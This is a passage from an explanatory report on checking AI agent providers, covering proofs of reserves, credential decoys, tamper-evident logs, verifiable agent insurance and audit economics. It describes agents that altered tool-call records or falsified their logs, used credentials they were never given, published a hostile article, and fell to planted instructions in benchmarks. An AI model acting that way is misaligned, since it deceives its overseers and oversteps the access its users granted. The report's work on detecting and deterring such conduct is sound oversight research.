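A signature does not show who owns the coins. In *Summa*, Mayne lists ways to cheat, such as two exchanges counting the same address or one exchange using a friend's address. The friend can sign the message without handing over the key. A signature also does not show that the coins are free from debt. The provider may have pledged them to a lender, or may owe wages and taxes that it can't otherwise pay.

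An exchange may also hold the coins only briefly. Exchanges have typically published proofs at long intervals, such as once a month, and Mohamed and Karame warn that an insolvent exchange could borrow assets shortly before each proof and return them afterward. *LPOR* (2026) likewise treats disclosed addresses as incomplete evidence, because the coins in them could be temporarily borrowed and the addresses don't show what the exchange owes.

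Providers and customers can make it harder to pass a proof of reserves with borrowed coins. Customers can choose the date of the proof without warning the provider, and anyone can search the history of a disclosed address for large sums that arrived just before a proof and left just after. If several exchanges sign at the same moment, customers can check whether the same address appears twice. Debts and pledges don't appear on the blockchain, so the provider should state in writing that it has not pledged its customers' coins, and accept liability if that is false.

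The lamp shop's $280 is held at an address used only for the shop, so its owner can look up the balance and ask the provider to sign a random phrase to show that it still controls the address. The owner doesn't need a Merkle tree or a total of all customers' balances.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and their costs

Exchanges often don't want to reveal their addresses, their customers' balances or the size of their business. With a zero-knowledge proof, an exchange can show a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The statement would be that no customer's balance is negative and that the exchange controls at least the sum of those balances.

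A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify the sum of customers' balances without seeing any private account. *Xiezhi* (Deng, Khabbazian and Clark, 2024) reports proofs about customers' balances that are under 10 kilobytes and take less than 8 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of customers. Customers still have to confirm that their own balances are in the list, so the proof does not remove the problem of customers who never check.

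Creating the proofs takes much more computing. Mohamed and Karame cite a report that Binance, a large exchange, needs about a minute on a 32-core machine for every 700 customers. At that rate, one machine would take about a day to cover a million. Another system, Notus, records each customer's transaction history, so a customer who skips several checks can still discover earlier tampering. Notus took about three minutes to process roughly 2,000 changed balances, while a large exchange may have around a million changes in that time.

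Mohamed and Karame compared the speed of four designs with 65,536 customers. DAPOL+ is a tree with hidden amounts, and the last row shows their own system.

| Design | Changed balances processed per second |
|---|---|
| DAPOL+ | 0.267 |
| Notus | 3.69 |
| Xiezhi | 145 |
| Mohamed and Karame | 369 |

Even the fastest system would process only about 66,000 changes in three minutes, so it could not keep up with a large exchange at its busiest. But a provider of AI agents might have 10,000 changes in a day, which it would process in less than half a minute. Processing time is therefore no longer a good reason for a smaller provider to publish proofs only once a month, although the fastest system is still a prototype.

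*LPOR* observes that ordinary users find even the simpler Merkle proofs difficult to use and can hardly inspect a zero-knowledge proof directly. The lamp shop's owner would have to trust whoever wrote the checking software, so it should come from someone other than the provider.

### Credentials that someone may have copied

None of these techniques works well for passwords, tokens and keys. The provider can prove that it still has the shop's password by logging in, but the owner's concern is that somebody else has it too. As with deleted files, nobody can prove that no copy exists, so the owner can only look for signs that somebody has used one.

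The best place to check a credential is the service that issued it. Many email companies and cloud hosts list recent logins and connected apps, often with times and approximate locations. The owner can compare this list with the agent's execution trace. Suppose the email company recorded 412 requests with the agent's token on Tuesday, but the trace contains only 409, and the other three came at 3 a.m. from a computer the company doesn't recognize. The owner should revoke the token immediately and investigate afterward.

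A perfect match between a service's records and the provider's ledger is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because some services don't record every time somebody reads a file. Many also delete their records after a few weeks, so the owner should download them regularly. A thief working from inside the provider's servers may look just like the agent. Private keys are harder to check because no company issues them or logs their use. The blockchain shows every transfer but not who signed it, so the owner has to compare the transfers with the provider's ledger. This comparison can't detect a thief who has copied a key but is waiting for the balance to grow before using it.

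Decoy credentials can provide an earlier warning. A decoy is a working or realistic-looking login, token or key that has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. The lamp shop could store the key to a wallet containing $5 next to the key for its real wallet and set up an alert for any withdrawal. It could also add a token that gives no access but triggers a message to the owner's phone when somebody tries it. Decoys cost very little. The alerts should go somewhere the agent can't read or delete them.

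An alert may mean theft, or it may mean that the agent found the decoy while working and tried it, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it found in an unrelated file. The owner would want to know in the second case too, because an agent that tries a harmless decoy might also try a real credential that nobody gave it.

An untouched decoy does not prove that the assets are safe, since a thief may take only the real key or recognize the trap. The owner should replace passwords and tokens every few months even if nothing seems wrong, and move the coins to a new wallet if there is any reason to think somebody has copied the key. This makes old copies useless, including any the owner never knew about.

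## Auditing what the agent did and paying for breaches

A correct balance or an unchanged hash shows that the lamp shop's assets are still there, but not how the agent has used them. Suppose the agent emailed the customer list to a rival shop, or paid Harlan $450 without the approval the owner required. All 1,214 files would still be in the folder, and the card statement would show an ordinary purchase. Somebody would have to examine the execution trace to find either breach.

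The provider normally stores the trace and has a motive to change it after a breach. Agents sometimes tamper with records too. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed.

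### Building a log that reveals changes

In a tamper-evident log, nobody can change an old entry without leaving a mismatch that others can find. The technique is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agents' work, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's method of linking time-stamped documents by their hashes. For the lamp shop, it could work like this:

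1. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, writes a numbered record of each action. Record 1 is reading Harlan's invoice, record 2 is paying $450, and record 3 is filing the receipt.
2. The harness hashes record 1 together with a starting value that identifies the session. It then hashes record 2 together with that result, and record 3 together with the next one.
3. It signs the latest hash and the number of records with a private key created for the session. The signed result is called a checkpoint.
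4. It sends the checkpoint to the owner's computer, which verifies the signature and keeps a copy.

If Tₙ is the record numbered n, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings, then

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ H(Tₙ))

The third hash therefore depends on all three records. If the provider later deletes the payment, the hashes after it change. The provider could recalculate and sign them all again, so the chain alone would not stop the provider. But the new chain wouldn't match the owner's old checkpoint. The owner needs only the newest checkpoint, because it covers every earlier record.

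The copy has to be outside the provider's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log a company keeps within its own systems still requires trust in that company. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a recorder for agents that run on the owner's own computer, using a Merkle tree instead of a chain. The recorder can use 448 bytes of data to prove that one record belongs to a log of 10,000, without disclosing the others. But an attacker with full control of the computer could rebuild the tree, so here too the owner should keep a copy of the root elsewhere.

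### Actions that never reach the log

A signature shows that a record has not changed since the harness signed it, but not that the record was true or that the harness recorded everything.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making aider, a coding agent, falsify its own log. In 14 runs aider left out something the model had written, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times. Logs can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. Another agent, SWE-agent, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor its own refusal. In one set of 28 ordinary runs, 19 had such gaps.

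Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better signatures can't reveal actions missing from the log. Suppose an agent makes two approved payments. In a second case, it makes the same two payments and a third that nobody approved, which the harness doesn't record. The logs are identical, so an auditor who sees only the log has to give the same verdict in both cases. "The agent complied" would be wrong in the second case and "the agent broke the rule" would be wrong in the first, so the auditor can only report that the question is undecidable.

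Showing that an agent broke a promise is easier than confirming that it kept it. A single payment that appears in the card issuer's records but not in a complete list of approvals is enough to show that the agent did not always ask first. Confirming that it always asked requires evidence that would have exposed any unapproved payment.

The remedy is a second record that the provider doesn't write. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between the harness and the model, and compared it with the harness's log in both directions. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered logs and flagged none of 84 unaltered ones. Without the ledger, the best language model detected about half of the alterations in an earlier set, and human readers detected 37%. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without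 trusting the framework.

The outside services that the lamp shop's agent already uses can provide a second record of some of its actions. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for every request it gets from an agent, encrypt it so that only the owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the provider could forge a receipt, because neither has the service's key. But a dishonest service could help the provider lie, and an action that involves no participating service would leave no receipt. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to take part.

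Approvals need independent evidence too. In Zhao's hypothetical case, an agent emails a document to a journalist after somebody clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The firm's policy requires an approval that names the recipient and the document, and the server that issues these approvals has no record of one. Zhao counts this as a breach because the agent's own software wrote the confirmation. By the same reasoning, an approval in the bank's app is better evidence for the lamp shop than an entry in the agent's log that the owner agreed.

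Zhao adds that nobody can check a vague promise. A promise such as "the agent always asks first" has to be restated to specify a particular rule, a set of actions, a period, which records will be used, and who writes them. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to keep logs automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

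### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua and colleagues turn promises into rules that a program can test, and have the provider deposit money to pay users when a rule is broken. They call this verifiable agent insurance, although no insurer is involved.

Before the lamp shop's agent starts work, the provider might promise that the agent will pay only approved suppliers and never more than $500 at a time. The provider chooses a ready-made payment rule and fills in the supplier list and the limit. It then sets a fixed payout and deposits enough money to cover at least one payout in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the money in escrow. The contract also stores hashes of the rule and its settings, so the provider can't quietly weaken them later. Other ready-made rules cover destructive actions without permission, actions outside a set scope, data sent to strangers, and excessive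 or repeated actions. A rule such as "never send money to people I don't like" is too subjective for the system.

While the agent works, a recorder in the harness logs each tool call, its result and any permission, and sends the owner a signed checkpoint after every record. A provider could still let a call run and never sign its record, so the recorder also signs a notice before each call, stating the tool and its inputs. The call goes ahead only after the owner's software has verified and stored the notice. The trace itself stays with the provider, but the recorder posts hashes to the blockchain, by default after ten records or 30 seconds, which gives some protection to owners who don't keep checkpoints.

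An owner who suspects a breach files a claim with the newest checkpoint and a bond, which goes to the provider if the claim fails. The contract sets aside the payout. The provider then has three days to send the trace to an independent verifier, who compares it with the hashes and runs the rule. If the agent broke the rule, the owner gets the payout and the bond back. If the provider sends no trace, or one that doesn't match, the owner wins by default, much as an English bailee loses if it can't show that it took care of missing goods. An owner who has no verdict after ten days can withdraw the claim and recover the bond.

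The team tried 16 claims on a live blockchain. In two of them, the agent had written a file outside its permitted folder, and the provider deleted the record before posting any hashes. Only the owner who filed with a checkpoint won, which shows why the owner's copy matters. The payouts and bonds were only ten billionths of an ether each, so the trial is weak evidence of how people would behave with real money at stake.

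The system adds little delay and costs little to run. Recording adds less than 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or less than 80 with signed checkpoints, while an agent in the team's tests took 3.8 seconds per call. Blockchain fees came to less than one cent per session, and filing a claim cost about half a cent.

The guarantee depends on two large assumptions, that the provider installs the recorder, unmodified, everywhere the agent can act, and that the verifier is honest. The system protects the lamp shop from a provider that edits the trace afterward, but not from one that leaves a tool unconnected to the recorder. Even an unmodified recorder captures only what passes through a tool call. If the agent runs a typed command that deletes files, a rule can require approval of that exact command but can't determine which files it removed.

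Hua and colleagues also considered how their rules would have applied to nine real incidents. A payment limit could have flagged the Lobstar Wilde transfer. In another incident, an agent published a hostile article about a programmer who had rejected its code. No rule fitted that case, because a program can't decide whether an article is defamatory.

### How many violations the rules catch

The researchers tested their rules on three benchmarks. AgentDojo plants an attacker's instructions in material that an agent reads while it handles banking, travel and office tasks. In τ³-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and ClawsBench gives an OpenClaw agent office work. The last two benchmarks didn't record every broken policy, so the team labeled 388 runs by majority vote of three language models.

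The table combines the results for the different models tested on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Runs with violations | Caught with original records | Caught with structured records | False alarms with structured records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not retested | 16 of 194 clean runs |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) | 5 of 51 |
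| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

The last row carries over AgentDojo's original results. With the original records, the overall false-alarm rate was 6.7%.

The improvement on τ³-bench came mostly from recording permission differently. Customers had given permission for changes through ordinary conversation, which a simple rule can't interpret. The researchers added a tool that asks for approval of a specific action and stores the answer as data. A provider could do the same for the lamp shop by giving the owner an approval button instead of relying on a typed "sure, go ahead".

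Plain language also caused 15 of the 22 false alarms. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address, but it wasn't on the list of permitted recipients. The other seven came from ambiguous policies, such as a ban on repeated requests that an agent triggered by rereading a document while editing it.

The labels are uncertain. Two people checked 30 runs from each benchmark and agreed with the models on 27 from τ³-bench and 24 from ClawsBench. They found five violations in the ClawsBench sample, and the models had found only one of them. Some of the runs labeled clean may therefore contain violations that neither the models nor the rules detected.

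### How often to audit

The owner doesn't have to examine every run, because a provider that expects a heavy penalty has a reason to behave even if audits are rare. Suppose the provider gains g by breaking a promise on one run, for example by skipping a costly check. An auditor examines a random fraction a of runs and detects a violation in an audited run with probability d. A provider that is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty P. Its expected profit from cheating is

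(1 − ad)g − adP

This is zero or less, so cheating doesn't pay, if

a ≥ g / (d(g + P))

If the gain is $100, the penalty is $10,000 and the detection rate is 0.8 (roughly the rate the insurance rules achieved with structured records), the minimum audit rate is 100 / (0.8 × 10,100), or about 1.2%. If the lamp shop's agent does 300 runs a month, auditing four of them is enough.

The share of runs that must be audited depends heavily on the penalty. If a liability cap limits the penalty to $240, the auditor has to examine 37% of runs. If a provider that is caught only has to give back the $100 it gained, audits can't deter cheating, because the formula would require auditing 125% of runs.

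Repeated cheating is easier to catch. At an audit rate of 1.2%, a provider that cheats on one run has about a 1% chance of being caught, but one that cheats on 100 runs has a 63% chance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an auditor inspects eight of a company's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the faults in them. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one year and 69% over three. The paper recommends improving detection and choosing inspections better rather than hiring more auditors.

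The formula assumes that the auditor keeps to the announced rate, which may be hard. If the penalty is large, an owner may stop checking because they think the provider wouldn't dare cheat. In the standard model of such contests, a larger penalty leads to fewer audits but the same amount of cheating. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". The contract should therefore fix the audit rate in advance and have software select the runs after they finish, so that neither side can reduce the audits or predict which runs will be checked.

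A single audit rate may not suit every provider. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows that when an auditor checks everyone equally often, those with the least to lose are the last to be deterred. A new provider with a small deposit and no reputation therefore needs more frequent audits than an established one. The paper also finds that stopping all cheating is worth the cost only if audits are nearly free.

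The penalty affects accidental breaches through the provider's decisions. A model that sends the customer list to the wrong address by mistake hasn't weighed a gain against the risk of a penalty, but its provider does weigh costs when it decides whether to pay for narrower tokens, approval steps and testing. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a company complies if the cost of doing so is less than the probability of detection times the sum of the penalty and its other losses. If the probability is 1%, the penalty $10,000 and the lost business $500, the provider should be willing to spend up to $105 on prevention. Audits reduce accidents only to the extent that such spending can prevent them.

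### Why most alarms would be false

A detector that works well on a benchmark can produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where violations are rarer. Suppose 2% of 10,000 runs contain a violation. At the rates Hua and colleagues report for structured records, their rules would flag about 160 of the 200 runs with violations and about 725 of the 9,800 clean runs, so only 18% of the 885 flags would be correct. In the benchmarks, 96% of flags were correct because about 70% of the runs contained a violation.

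The 18% figure is rough. The reported rates count whole runs, so a run with a violation counts as caught even if the rules flagged the wrong action in it. The rates also depend on the mix of benchmarks. AgentDojo, where the violations are successful attacks, supplied most of the detections and 16 of the 22 false alarms. With the τ³-bench results alone, about 39% of flags would be correct, but that estimate is based on a single false alarm.

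False alarms matter most when a flag automatically triggers a penalty. With the numbers from the audit formula, an honest provider would pay an average of about $9 in undeserved penalties per clean run, or roughly $2,700 a month for the lamp shop's 300 runs. No provider could afford that on a $20 subscription. A person should therefore review each flag before anyone pays the $10,000 penalty. With four audited runs a month, the lamp shop would get a flag about once every three months, and the owner could often settle it by answering a question such as "Did you ask the agent to email this address?"

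Verifiable agent insurance has no such review. It pays if the agent broke the rule as written, even if the user had asked for the action. A careful provider would write narrower rules to avoid paying for harmless runs, and those rules would miss some real violations. The best policy when audits make mistakes is also unsettled. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) works out efficient audit policies for strategic agents but leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

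### Surprise examinations

The SEC's custody rule requires many investment advisers to undergo a surprise examination each year, in which an independent accountant verifies all the client assets in the adviser's custody, according to the SEC's *Advisers with Custody* (2017). Under SEC guidance in the Federal Register (2010), the accountant chooses the date without warning the adviser and varies it from year to year. The accountant confirms clients' cash directly with the custodian, according to the Federal Register's *Custody of Funds or Securities of Clients by Investment Advisers* (2009). An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must notify the SEC within one business day, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Surprise! SEC Approves Amendments to the Custody Rule* (2010).

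These examinations can become predictable. Reinhart's *SEC Alert Highlights Common Deficiencies in Compliance with the Custody Rules* reports that SEC staff found some taking place at the same time each year. An examiner can also be too friendly. A JD Supra article about an accounting firm whose examinations had come under suspicion compares the problem to car inspections in a state where everybody knew "a guy" who would pass any car. Verifiable agent insurance has the same weakness if the provider picks the verifier.

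The SEC's system checks whether the assets exist, so it would miss the leaked customer list. Verifiable agent insurance checks conduct, but only after a user complains, so it would miss a leak nobody noticed. The lamp shop needs a combination of the two, in which an outsider examines the agent's conduct on runs the provider can't predict.

The SEC also exempts advisers from surprise examinations if they have custody only because they can deduct their own fees, which gives them little control over clients' money (SEC, 2025). Auditors of AI agents could likewise skip an agent that can only read files on public products and concentrate on those that can spend money or delete data.

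### The Agentic Risk Standard

A fixed payout for a broken rule may be much smaller than the owner's loss. The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Quantifying Trust*, deals with the loss itself. Its designers come from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies, Virtuals Protocol and T54 Labs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*

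For a task such as writing a report, the user risks little more than the fee. The standard puts the fee in escrow and releases it to the provider only if an evaluator accepts the work. For a task that involves the user's own money, an underwriter can also cover losses for a premium. In the paper's example, Andy asks an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The agent's provider charges a $2 fee, which goes into escrow. The underwriter charges Andy $0.20 and requires the provider to put up $1 in collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter repays Andy up to an agreed limit, and the provider may lose its collateral. If the provider refuses to put up collateral, the task can continue only if Andy accepts the whole risk.

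The researchers simulated 5,000 such tasks, with an average failure rate of 15%. When the premium matched the underwriter's expected loss, cover reduced users' losses by 61%, but the underwriter went bankrupt. A 10% markup kept it solvent. At a 100% markup, the share of tasks with cover fell from 45% to 13%, and the reduction in losses fell to 24%. The simulation used invented behavior, so the percentages are not forecasts.

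When the simulated underwriter overlooked every risk, its premiums fell so low that 82% of tasks had cover, and it ran up enormous losses. Low premiums and many customers therefore don't show buyers that an underwriter will be able to pay claims. *Quantifying Trust* identifies pricing the risk as the main difficulty, and nobody yet has long claims histories for AI agents. Verifiable agent insurance avoids part of this difficulty by paying a fixed sum, but its provider still has to decide how large a reserve to keep.

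### Privacy, moral hazard and small users

An audit can expose the information it is meant to protect. The lamp shop's trace contains customers' addresses and suppliers' prices, and under verifiable agent insurance the verifier receives all of it when the owner files a claim. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a less intrusive design that encrypts the contents of each record and lets the holder disclose records one at a time. This works well for a single disputed payment but less well for a random audit, because an auditor who sees only selected records may miss the one that matters. Figuera's receipts contain hashes of what the agent sent and received, so outsiders couldn't read the details. But each receipt also has an unencrypted reference to the agent's token, which would let outsiders count how often the agent used a service.

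Payouts create moral hazard, the tendency of people who are protected against a loss to take more risks or even cause the loss. A user could plant instructions that trick the agent into breaking a rule, then claim the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because they think an agent should follow its rules whoever tries to mislead it. This is reasonable for small payouts, but a $10,000 payout for a harmless $5 payment would attract people who provoke breaches full-time. The bond doesn't deter them, since they get it back when their claim succeeds. A better arrangement would pay the user only for the actual loss and send the rest of the penalty to a fund that neither side controls. The provider would still pay the full $10,000, and the user would gain nothing by causing a breach.

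Providers can abuse the system too. A provider that knows a reliable way to make its agent break a rule could do this in its own sessions and collect the reserve before its customers file their claims. Everyone could see that the reserve was empty, but customers would still have to wait for their money.

Small users may benefit least from these arrangements. The lamp shop's owner would have to store checkpoints, notice a breach, put up a bond and use a cryptocurrency wallet. The reserve may also be too small for a fault that affects everyone. In Hua and colleagues' example, the provider deposits one ether and promises a tenth of an ether per claim. If a bad update caused the same breach for 200 customers, the first ten would get their money and the other 190 would wait until somebody added more.

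Customers could share the work by hiring one auditor. If 200 shops each had 300 runs a month, an audit rate of 1.2% would select about 740 of the 60,000 runs. If 2% of runs had violations, the rules would flag about 66 of the selected runs, about 12 of them correctly. One person could probably review all the flagged runs in a few days, and no shop owner would have to read a trace.
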